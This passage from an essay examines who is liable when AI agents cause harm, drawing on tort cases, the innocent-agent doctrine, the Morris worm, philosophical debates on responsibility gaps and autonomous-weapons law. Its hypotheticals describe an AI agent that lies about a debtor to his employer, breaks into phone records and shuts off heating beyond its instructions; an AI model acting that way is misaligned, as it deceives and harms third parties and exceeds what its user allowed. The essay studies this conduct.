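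Edward Briney testified that he did not intend to injure anyone. Justice Larson, dissenting, wanted a jury to decide whether the couple had meant to shoot an intruder or only to frighten one. Without proof of an intent to kill or seriously injure, he would have held them liable only for negligence. The majority's approach is easy to defend on these facts, because it is hard to see what a loaded shotgun aimed at leg height was for if not to injure someone. It would be much harder to infer an intent to harm from an instruction to recover debts.

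A spring gun also cannot tell a burglar from anyone else. The Supreme Court of Iowa listed a Virginia criminal case in which a spring gun in a shoe repair shop killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door. Not knowing who would come through the door did not excuse the owner, just as not knowing who will be hurt does not excuse a bomber. Iowa later made it a crime to set a spring gun or trap that can cause serious injury, even if nobody is hurt (Iowa Code, *Spring guns and traps*, 2017).

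Meyerowitz (2019), in the law journal column *Landmarks*, treated *Katko* as a precedent for security robots. A robot might be better than a wire at recognizing a policeman, but better recognition would not have helped the Brineys, because Katko was the kind of intruder they had set the gun for.

### Keeping a dangerous animal

Animals can hurt people without their keepers arranging it, and common law judges developed separate rules for this. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable, much as a blaster is. In *Filburn v. People's Palace* (1890), an elephant at an exhibition in London attacked a man. The exhibitors had to pay even though the jury found that they did not know the elephant was dangerous. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a barking dog frightened a docile, trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth with people inside. The circus was strictly liable because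 the law classes elephants as a dangerous species, however tame or well trained the individual animal is.

The keeper of a tame animal is strictly liable only if the keeper knew that the animal had a dangerous tendency. In *Cox v. Burbidge* (1863), a horse that had strayed onto a road kicked a child. The owner was not liable, because horses do not ordinarily kick passers-by and nobody had shown that he knew this one would. A keeper without such knowledge can still be liable for negligence. But California and many other American states have statutes that make dog owners pay for bites even if they had no warning.

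*A Selection of Cases on the Law of Torts* (Ames, Smith and Pound, 1919), a Harvard casebook, puts injuries by animals in a chapter on harm that is neither intended nor negligent. The same chapter contains *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the leading English case on liability for something that escapes from one's land, in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. In all these cases, the defendant is liable because they chose to keep something dangerous.

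Keeping a dangerous animal carelessly can also be a crime. Under a California statute quoted in *People v. Schneider*, keepers who know an animal is dangerous commit a felony if they deliberately let it roam or keep it without ordinary care, and it then kills someone who had taken reasonable precautions.

If courts treated AI agents like elephants, whoever kept one would have to pay for the damage it did, even if it had behaved well before. Treating agents like horses and dogs would instead require a victim to show that the user or developer knew of the tendency that caused the harm. In Case B, that requirement would help the user more than a developer whose own tests had shown the tendency.

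### Setting a dog on someone

Early one morning in November 1988, Diana Gutierrez was walking to a restaurant in California to pick up her boyfriend. Marie Nealis ran up to her, screaming insults, then shouted "Get her! Get her!" A Doberman came out from behind a car and bit Gutierrez in the leg. A few minutes earlier, Nealis had urged the same dog to attack the boyfriend.

In *People v. Nealis* (1991), the appellate judges of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled that a dog can be a deadly weapon. A jury had convicted Nealis of assault with a deadly weapon, and she argued on appeal that a dog could not be one. California courts had already accepted that a pillow, or an apple with a pin in it, could be a deadly weapon if someone used it in a way likely to kill or seriously injure. The judges saw no reason to exclude a dog that attacks on command, whether or not anyone had trained it to, provided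 it is big and strong enough relative to the victim. They cited similar rulings from Kansas, Michigan, Georgia, New Jersey, New York and Massachusetts.

Nealis also pointed out that California already had an offence for owners whose dogs bite people. The Los Angeles Superior Court replied that this offence was for careless owners, whereas she had ordered the attack. The same Doberman could therefore fall under either law, depending on what its owner did.

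The Massachusetts ruling went further, because the dog in that case never attacked anyone. In November 1972, a man named Tarrant entered an apartment with a kitchen knife and a German shepherd, woke the occupant, and took money and other things. He threatened to kill the occupant for lying about a radio. Meanwhile, the dog wandered around the room, came within a couple of feet of the bed, and went to Tarrant when he called it.

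In *Commonwealth v. Tarrant* (1975), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the armed robbery conviction of a man who had a knife and a dog with him. The knife would probably have been enough, but the judges could not tell whether the jury had relied on it, so they had to decide whether the dog counted as a dangerous weapon. They held that an object not designed as a weapon can become one in a robbery if it appears able to do harm, the victim reasonably sees it that way, and the robber intends to use that fear. They compared the dog to an unloaded gun, which they had earlier treated as a dangerous weapon. They also approved a proposed definition that covered any weapon or device "whether animate or inanimate".

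The judges treated the dog as a weapon even though a dog chooses when to jump and where to bite, and may disobey. Their rulings apply to AI agents only within limits. A "deadly weapon" in these statutes must be able to kill or seriously injure someone, or at least appear able to. Threatening emails don't meet that test, but an agent that shuts off a debtor's heating in midwinter might. The Supreme Court of California has also distinguished objects that are deadly weapons in themselves from those that become deadly through use, and cited *Nealis* as an example of the second kind. A general-purpose agent would also be of the second kind. This helps a prosecutor against the user who gave the order, but does little against a developer, whose nearest counterpart is the dog's breeder or trainer.

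### Innocent agents

Criminal law reaches a similar result through the *innocent agent* doctrine when the go-between is a person who is not responsible for their actions. If a person deliberately uses a small child, or someone who does not understand what is happening, to carry out a crime, courts treat that person as having committed it.

In the English case of *R v. Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Some days later the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder. She had not expected the boy to give the baby the laudanum, but it killed the person she meant to kill, and neither the nurse nor the boy knew what it was.

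Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, applied the doctrine to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In one example, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn down the factory at night. In another, the owner of a household robot orders it to attack any intruder. Hallevy treats the robot as the innocent agent and the programmer or owner as the criminal, and compares the owner to someone who orders a dog to attack trespassers. The same reasoning would apply to Case A if the harassment is a crime.

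Hallevy did not think this model works when an AI system commits an offence that nobody programmed or ordered. For such cases he borrowed a rule about accomplices, under which someone who joins in one crime can also be guilty of another that was its natural and probable consequence. If the programmer or user intended no crime but should have foreseen this one, Hallevy would convict them only of an offence that requires negligence. If they intended one crime and the system committed a different but foreseeable one, he would treat them as if they had intended both. His third model would make the AI system itself criminally liable, a much more radical idea that an analogy with dogs is not enough to support.

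The proposal about unintended crimes has limited reach in Case B because most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness. A user who was merely careless about what the agent might write would usually have committed no offence. The part about intended crimes reaches further but is more open to objection. If the agent in Case A went beyond threats and emptied the debtor's bank account, the user could be convicted of a theft they had never contemplated, because it was foreseeable. This would come close to punishing carelessness as if it were intent, and critics have long made the same objection to the accomplice rule.

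### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, by using arrangements that let users of one machine into another without a password, and by guessing passwords.

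Morris did not want the worm to disrupt anything. He knew that several copies would slow a computer down and eventually crash it, so he had the worm check whether each computer already had a copy. A programmer could have kept the worm out by making a computer falsely answer "yes". To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes", but he badly underestimated how often it would do so.

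Morris released the worm on November 2, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

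The Act punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that the government had to prove that he intended the loss as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that it did not. The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. Congress had chosen the stricter word to protect people who access someone else's files by accident. Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, writes in the *New York University Law Review* that another appeals court read a later version of the provision the same way in *United States v. Sablan* (1996).

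*Morris* is a useful precedent for people who want to hold someone responsible for software that gets out of hand. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert about recent intrusions by AI agents, cites it because the worm did its damage without further direction from its creator. But the decision interpreted only one statute, and Morris was less surprised by the damage than this suggests. He foresaw that extra copies could crash computers, which is why he included the check, and he was wrong only about how many there would be. He had also designed the worm to carry out all of the break-ins.

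Suppose instead that a user asks an agent to find a debtor's new address, and the agent guesses its way into a phone company's records without being told to. The Second Circuit required intent to gain unauthorized access, which this user lacked, so the prosecution would fail. Cohen and colleagues point out that the Act now has an offence of recklessly causing damage, and argue that disabling a powerful model's safeguards could count as reckless. But that offence also requires intentional access without authorization, so recklessness about the damage is not enough. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system gains the access.

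### Giving an agent an order

Case A fits most of these decisions fairly well. The user aimed the agent at a named debtor, as Nealis aimed her Doberman at Gutierrez, and would have had no right to send the threats in person. It doesn't matter that the user was asleep, just as it didn't matter that the Brineys were miles from their farmhouse. An agent can therefore have the role of a weapon even though it chooses the words and the timing, if a person directs it at the victim.

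Nobody directed the agent at the debtor in Case B, so the closest rules are those about keeping or releasing something dangerous. Somebody can still be liable under them, but judges developed them for things that do harm in only a few ways. A keeper who knows that a dog bites knows what to guard against, but an agent can write to an employer, open an account or hire a stranger. A developer who has seen it lie to a customer may not expect it to shut off someone's heating. As with foreseeability, much would depend on how broadly a court described the tendency that the developer knew about. However, copies of a model, unlike dogs, have much the same tendencies, so a developer who receives complaints from thousands of users may know far more about the next copy than a keeper can know about a new dog.

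Agents also plan how to carry out their instructions. The agent in Case B writes to the employer because that might make the debtor pay, which is what the user asked for. A loose dog bites whoever is nearby, and the bite serves no purpose of its owner's. The harm in Case B is therefore more closely tied to the user's instruction than a loose dog's bite is to anything its owner did, although the user never requested the harm.

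Language makes it harder to tell whether a person directed the agent at all. "Get her!" was unambiguous, but "Do whatever it takes to make him pay" might be an order to harass or just an impatient request for results, and a court would have to look at what else the user wrote and knew. An agent can also use language to get people to do the harm. If the employer in Case B believes the accusations and fires the debtor, the employer is a deceived go-between, like the nurse's son in *Michael*. But the boy was carrying out the plan of a mother who wanted the baby dead, and in Case B there is no such person behind the deception for a court to convict.

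## Philosophical arguments about responsibility for machines that choose

The gun-rights slogan "guns don't kill people, people do" fits Case A, where the user named the debtor and wanted the harassment. It fits Case B less well, because nobody chose to send false accusations to the debtor's employer. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is responsible for harm of this kind, mostly using examples of robots and autonomous weapons.

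### Neutral tools

The slogan is a popular form of the *value-neutrality thesis*, the view that technologies are neither good nor bad in themselves and that only what people do with them has moral value. Philosophers seldom defend this view explicitly, but Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. In his 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", Pitt accepts that people build things for a purpose but denies that the things contain their makers' values. He takes a value to be something that motivates a person to act, and he argues that nobody can find one by examining an object. For example, a pistol looks the same whether its maker hoped to sell it to the police or to bank robbers.

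The French philosopher Bruno Latour argued in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, that a person and a gun together form a new actor, whose goal may differ from the one the person started with. In his example, someone who wanted only to injure an enemy picks up a gun and now wants to kill. "You are a different person with the gun in your hand," Latour wrote, and the gun changes too, from a sporting gun into a weapon. He therefore rejected both the slogan that people, not guns, kill people and the opposite slogan that guns kill people. He concluded that people and things must share responsibility for what they do together.

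Latour's account works better as an explanation of killings than as a guide to blame. A gun may help to explain why a quarrel ended in a death, but it makes no sense to blame or punish the gun. The account also doesn't fully fit AI agents, because Latour's gunman comes to want to kill, while the user in Case B is asleep and never acquires the goal of ruining the debtor's reputation.

Pitt's defence has a different problem with Case B. Calling a gun neutral does not excuse anyone, because somebody decided to shoot. John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about robots, pointed out in a post for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that autonomous weapons "can kill people by themselves". Pitt could answer that only people have values, so any values involved in Case B belong to the user and the developer. But the user wanted to recover some money and the developer wanted to sell a useful product,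 and neither decided to defame anybody. Since Pitt also thinks that every decision involves values, either nobody decided to write to the employer, or the agent did and is not a neutral tool.

### The machine that learns

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users do not expect that.

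Matthias argued that this arrangement fails when machines learn. He imagined a lift in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The lift is not faulty in the usual sense, because it learns by trial and error and some errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this one. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for such behaviour and unrealistic to give up the machines.

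The loss of control comes in degrees. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix any mistake. Someone who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned and can only test it, and if the network keeps learning while in use, the tests go out of date. An AI agent whose model stays fixed after training falls between these extremes. Its developer cannot tell what it will do by reading the model, but can try it on thousands of tasks before releasing it.

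Such tests produce statistics, but Matthias did not think statistics help. In a footnote he gave the example that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and dismissed the figure because it does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. That standard is too strict, because blasters and bombers cannot predict exactly what damage they will do either, and nobody accepts that as an excuse.

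In another footnote, Matthias acknowledges that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point" from responsibility for what the lift did. Much of the later debate is about how far these two kinds of responsibility differ.

### A robot war crime

Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

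He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, and that killing people without meeting this condition treats them "like vermin". He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically do. He counts anti-personnel mines among them because nobody decides which people a mine will kill. This standard is demanding, and the case of the absent bomber counts against it.

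Sparrow later argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers and may even convey disrespect. A response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), called this distinction illusory. It is hard to see how a shell fired at strangers many miles away conveys more respect than a drone does.

### Blaming the programmer

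Sparrow would blame the aircraft's programmers only if they had been negligent. If they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, he thinks the army took over responsibility by using it anyway. He also thinks an autonomous system will by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

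Comparing programmers to parents does not help Sparrow's argument much. Parents stop being responsible for their grown children largely because the children can be held responsible themselves, and Sparrow denies that the aircraft can be. A machine that cannot be held responsible is more like a small child, and parents who leave a small child alone with matches are to blame for any fire the child starts. Programmers can also test many copies of a system and correct it with an update, which parents cannot do with a child.

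Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the idea that the machine makes its own decisions. He regards an autonomous weapon as a social institution in physical form, a set of procedures that people worked out in advance. In a shorter version of the argument, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he writes that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out such procedures. He holds the people involved responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to, and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, and Robillard sees nothing troubling about the resulting responsibility gap.

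Robillard's account fits a weapon that applies a list of rules better than it fits the agent in Case B. Nobody wrote a procedure for contacting employers. The developer trained a model on a vast amount of text and many tasks, and the agent formed the plan by applying what it had learned to one debtor. It is hard to call the letter an earlier human decision. But Robillard's test of what people knew or should have known doesn't require the letter to be one, and it applies equally well to side effects that nobody decided on.

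### Blaming the commander

The officer who sends the aircraft into battle is a more natural person to blame. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and armies already hold that officer responsible if the wrong people die. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but rejects it for weapons that choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence these choices without determining them. He argues that blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine chooses more for itself.

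Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that responsibility requires control but argues that the officer has enough of it. By his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

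Suppose an officer orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for fighters. The officer did not control whether the drone bombed those particular soldiers, since in similar situations the same order would have led it to bomb someone else or nobody. But without the order, there would have been no drone over the region that might bomb people, so the officer did control whether there was one. Himmelreich calls the presence of such a drone a "probabilistic outcome", and argues that controlling it satisfies the control requirement for responsibility.

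Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but this is no excuse. He also describes the leader of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger. The climber and one ranger die. The leader must explain the decision and perhaps apologize, but may deserve no blame if the risk was worth taking.

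These examples are persuasive about control, but the outcome the officer controls includes the possibility that the drone bombs nobody, so this control amounts to little more than deciding whether to launch it. Sparrow could agree that the officer is responsible for the launch and still say that nobody is responsible for the massacre. Himmelreich's drone also makes a mistake, whereas Sparrow's aircraft has correctly identified that the soldiers are surrendering. An officer who knows the drone's error rate is aware that it could make mistakes, but may have no reason to expect a deliberate massacre.

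In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) describes self-driving cars and military robots as junior partners of the people who set their goals, supervise them, and can stop or update them. He thinks it is misleading to picture these machines as acting alone. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Nyholm says the same of people who work with robots, although it may be hard to tell which of those people is most responsible. When a self-driving Google car hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some of the responsibility. After a fatal crash in May of that year, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible".

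Nyholm would decide between such people by asking who can start or stop the machine, who is best placed to watch it, whose preferences it follows, and who understands at least roughly how it works. In Case B the answers point to different people. The user could have stopped the agent but was asleep. The developer understands the agent better but has never heard of the debtor. Nyholm sees the same difficulty with a privately owned self-driving car, where the traveller sets the goal but the manufacturer determines how the car pursues it.

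Even if software cannot be a partner in anything, Nyholm's conclusion still follows, because people are also responsible for how they use instruments. He admits that there could be a real responsibility gap if people completely lost control of a robot and could not turn it off. Case B is different because the user could have supervised the agent but went to bed.

### Punishing the machine

Sparrow also considers holding the aircraft itself responsible. He thinks something can be morally responsible only if it can be appropriately punished or rewarded. One could dock a robot's wages, confine it or destroy it, but he doubts that this would count as punishment unless the robot suffered. The suffering would have to be real enough that anyone who punished an innocent robot would feel they had wronged it. Such a robot would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a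 human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever meet this condition.

Danaher argued in 2016 that robots could also create a *retribution gap*. After an injury, people usually want to punish whoever is to blame, but if a robot caused the injury, the robot is not fit for punishment, and perhaps no human deserves to be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a military version, the objection that an autonomous robot leaves "no appropriate subject of punishment".

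A retribution gap can remain after the victim has been fully compensated. Nyholm describes a proposal by the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that everyone who uses a self-driving car should pay for accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. They argue that all users take the same risk, and those whose cars hit someone are just unlucky. Nyholm notes that many people would find this insufficient because it gives them nobody to punish. In Case B, an insurer could pay the debtor's lost wages, but the debtor may also want whoever told the lies to suffer for it.

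Wanting to punish somebody does not show that anybody deserves it. Landslides kill people too, and survivors can usually accept that nobody is to blame. Himmelreich notes that his own definition of a responsibility gap also covers harm by animals, so he hesitates to call such gaps a moral problem in themselves. The more practical danger is that angry people will blame someone anyway, such as the last engineer to touch the software, though experiments would have to show whom people actually blame.

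Punishment is also only one part of holding people responsible. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. Himmelreich distinguishes between judging someone's character, blaming or resenting them, and asking them to justify what they did. A debtor can demand that the developer explain why it released an agent that lies, before anyone knows whether a person there deserves resentment. Tigard's title therefore seems right about explanations, since somebody will nearly always owe one, but it is less convincing about blame. Santoni de Sio (2021) distinguishes several kinds of responsibility gap and criticizes those who dismiss the whole problem as false.

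### Child soldiers

Sparrow has argued that neither the people nor the machine can fairly be blamed. He explains how this is possible by comparing the machine to a child soldier. A child with a rifle makes real decisions but does not fully understand their moral significance, and so does not deserve punishment. The child's commanders do not control these decisions. A child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, so Sparrow's point is not that children are unreliable.

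He infers that there is a space between simple tools, whose effects are the responsibility of whoever uses them, and full moral agents, who are responsible for themselves. He expects robots to enter this space and stay there for the foreseeable future. (Child soldiers are also one of four analogies for autonomous weapons that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has examined.)

Robillard denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. If such a weapon really makes decisions, he argues, it is responsible for them, and it also has rights or interests, so reprogramming it or sending it to war might wrong it. If it does not, the people who designed and used it are responsible. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025) he repeats the argument and adds that he does not expect any AI program ever to be conscious. He worries that talk of a gap encourages engineers to think they are not responsible.

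The worry is reasonable, but the argument overlooks that something can make real decisions without being fully responsible for them, as a six-year-old or a dog does. Himmelreich uses the term "merely minimal agent" for anything that can form beliefs and decide but cannot be responsible, and he assumes that autonomous weapons are of this type. Sparrow appears to be right that there is something between a tool and a moral agent.

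Child soldiers also create a problem for Sparrow, because people do hold someone responsible when child soldiers massacre a village. They blame the adults who armed the children, even if no adult ordered the massacre, and international criminal law makes it a war crime to use children under fifteen as fighters. Part of this blame is for what the adults did to the children, which has no equivalent in the case of machines if software cannot be wronged. The rest is for giving rifles to people who could not be trusted with them, and that applies equally to arming machines that cannot be trusted.

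Nyholm's example of a bank robbery does not settle the question either, because the adult in it planned the robbery, as the user in Case A planned the harassment. The agent in Case B is more like a child soldier who shoots prisoners without orders.

Sparrow also assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false even when the agent is an adult human. A man who hires a contract killer is responsible for the murder, and so is the killer. A dealer guilty of negligent entrustment shares responsibility with the customer who fires the gun. One person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If the dealer is still responsible when the killer is fully responsible, it is unclear why he would not be when the killer is a machine that cannot be responsible.

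### Releasing something that chooses

The user in Case B gave the agent a task, access to email and a night without supervision, and the developer decided to sell the agent. Both can be responsible for releasing an agent that makes its own choices, even if neither is responsible for the letter to the employer, which the agent chose.

Whether this is enough for blame depends mainly on what they knew. Nyholm considers someone who uses equipment run by a randomizing algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that nobody can predict or control it. He thinks this person can clearly be responsible for the harm it does. The person knowingly took a risk, and the unpredictability would be an odd excuse when it was the reason for caution.

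Suppose the developer's tests show that the agent makes a false accusation in one of every 200 debt collection jobs. A user who has seen only the product page does not know this, and is at most careless for not checking. Another user saw the agent lie about a different debtor last month and runs it again without restrictions. This user knowingly risks someone else's reputation to save some work, and deserves blame for it.

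The developer is in a different position because of scale. If 10,000 users each give the agent one such job, it will falsely accuse about 50 people. The developer can be almost certain that some people will be falsely accused without knowing which ones, much like the killer with two captives, who knows that somebody will die but not who. This also shows why Matthias was wrong to set statistics aside, since an error that nobody could predict in a single case can be predictable across thousands.

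Being certain that a product will hurt somebody is not enough to make its maker blameworthy. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, but few people regard them as killers. Blame also depends on how serious the harm is, what the product is good for, and how easily the maker could have made it safer. The developer has little excuse if it could have prevented most of the 50 accusations by having the agent ask permission before contacting third parties. The debtors also get nothing in return for the risk, unlike most people who travel in cars.

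Even the reckless user did not lie about anyone, and people normally blame someone less for taking a risk of one in 200 than for lying deliberately. Suppose two users take this risk and seem equally reckless, but only one user's agent harms someone with a false accusation. Philosophers call this the problem of *moral luck*, and some accept that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control.

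Himmelreich also mentions *tracing* theories, on which people can be responsible for something they could not control if it resulted from an earlier choice they could control. The usual example is a driver who is too drunk to brake in time but is responsible for the crash because they chose to get drunk and drive. By the same reasoning, the reckless user could be responsible for the letter itself as well as for the risk. But everyone knows what alcohol does to drivers, and the user who saw only the product page had no similar warning. Tracing the letter back to that user's decision to start the agent therefore does not by itself make the user blameworthy.

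If the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and found nothing, and the user had taken sensible precautions, there might be nobody to blame. Robillard would call this an accident, like an unforeseeable equipment failure. Unlike failed equipment, the agent picked out the debtor and acted to achieve a goal, which may make the harm much harder for the debtor to accept. But this difference does not mean that the user or the developer knew any more about the risk.

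### What a machine needs in order to choose

Sparrow's argument requires a machine whose choices remove people's responsibility without making the machine itself responsible. He admits that he cannot fully explain what such choices would be. He and Nyholm both accept that unpredictability is not enough to remove people's responsibility. A machine's ability to find its own means to a goal is not enough either. AI agents have this ability, but so do hunting dogs, and people are still responsible for the dogs they let loose.

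If choosing instead means acting on reasons with an understanding of right and wrong, it is easier to see how a machine's choice could be its own, but such a machine would also be a much better candidate for blame. Sparrow can hold that the machine makes its own choices without being to blame for them only by adding that nothing can deserve blame unless it can suffer. Someone who rejects that condition and thinks moral understanding is enough would have to say that the machine is responsible for what it does.

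Nyholm sets a different standard for what he calls responsible agency. The agent must be able to understand criticism, and to defend or change what it does on the basis of principles. In 2017 he could safely say that a self-driving car fails this test because it cannot discuss its reasons, but present AI agents can. If the user in Case B asked the agent the next morning why it wrote to the employer, it would probably give a fluent explanation and apologize. It is unclear whether the agent would understand what it was saying, and an apology from something that cannot feel regret may mean little to the debtor.

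An AI agent can therefore be too autonomous to serve as a weapon and still not be the kind of thing that deserves blame. The agent in Case B made a choice that would be blameworthy if a person made it, and guns and ordinary bombs make no such choices. The user and the developer may still be to blame. Similarly, a landlord who sends a stranger to collect the rent, without asking how he goes about it, is partly to blame if the stranger threatens the tenants.

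## How the law of war classifies autonomous weapons

Armed forces already own machines that select targets, and governments readily call them weapons. Lawyers in this field have therefore had to work out how a weapon that makes some of the choices affects human responsibility. They mostly accept that these machines are weapons but disagree about whether the rules for weapons are enough.

### The American definition

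Directive 3000.09 has set United States policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted that year by FAS, an American science policy group, covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons, but it can't be used to decide whether an autonomous machine is a weapon in the first place. Software that picks its own targets falls outside the definition unless it is already part of a weapon system.

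The Department of Defense reissued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023. The directive still requires commanders and operators to use these systems with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a yearly review after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

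CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Software that never fires anything itself could then count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

### Mines and homing munitions

Weapons that strike targets no person individually chose are much older than AI. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof sorts weapons into four groups in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018). Inert weapons, such as stones and rifles, need a person to operate them when they are used. Automated weapons, such as landmines, act later without a person, but only in response to a preset trigger. Semi-autonomous weapons need a person either to select the target or to engage it, and Crootof puts most "fire and forget" missiles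 in this group. Autonomous weapons both select and engage targets by themselves. Her examples include Israel's Harpy, which flies over an area, identifies enemy radar emitters and destroys them, and the American Aegis system, which has a mode for shooting down incoming missiles when the crew is presumed to be incapacitated.

On this view, neither the mine nor any person selects the victim. The distinction between mines and autonomous weapons is hard to maintain, though. A missile that homes in on radar signals also responds to a trigger that someone set in advance, yet the philosopher Nathan Wood counts such missiles and homing torpedoes as autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026).

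An officer can predict roughly what these weapons will hit by mistake, whatever they are called. Wood notes that a missile built to find military radar may strike a civilian radar station. An anti-tank weapon that recognizes vehicles by sound or ground vibration may strike a tractor. The officer can learn this beforehand and keep the weapon away from farmland. Anti-personnel mines also work in a simple, predictable way, but they stay in the ground after the soldiers have left and the fields have gone back to civilian use, so nobody can predict whom they will injure. Many countries banned them by treaty in 1997.

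### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Crootof argues that customary law imposes the same duty on states that never joined the Protocol. Reviewers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment, and whether a treaty specifically bans it, as one bans blinding lasers.

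The autonomous weapons now in use have passed review, partly because armies use them in predictable surroundings or leave some decisions to a person. Crootof calls review a "low bar". A machine whose behaviour depends on its surroundings needs tests in many settings, and reviewers should clear it only for settings like those in the tests. Such testing is fairly easy for a system that operates in outer space and much harder for one that drives through towns.

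Machines that keep learning after the review pose a further problem, because the review process depends on someone noticing any important change before the altered weapon reaches the battlefield. Crootof suggests short deployments, regular checks and resets, or a ban on learning in the field. Compliance with the review requirement is poor even for ordinary weapons. Most states do not publicly acknowledge conducting reviews, and critics say a state can avoid one by presenting a new weapon as a small modification of an old one.

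If the machine counted as a combatant, it would not go through an Article 36 review, because armies don't review the design of soldiers. The law of war tries to control soldiers through training and the threat of punishment, and requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters. Crootof shows that the choice of label can decide whether an army may use the machine. It is lawful as a weapon because soldiers can use it in a way that spares civilians, but it would be unlawful as a combatant because, as of 2018, it could not reliably tell civilians from fighters by itself.

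### Four analogies

Crootof considered whether the law could treat an autonomous weapon like an ordinary weapon, a combatant, a child soldier or an animal used in combat, and thought all four analogies were misleading. She noticed that people on both sides of the debate over a ban switch between the weapon and combatant analogies whenever it suits their argument, and admitted she had done so herself.

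Under the *weapon* analogy, Article 36 and the bans on particular weapons apply. The analogy plays down the machine's ability to act independently, and that ability matters most after something goes wrong. If an officer launches an autonomous weapon with good reason to trust it, and it unexpectedly destroys a hospital, the officer has committed no war crime, because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. The law treats the destruction as an accident, and the victims may get nothing.

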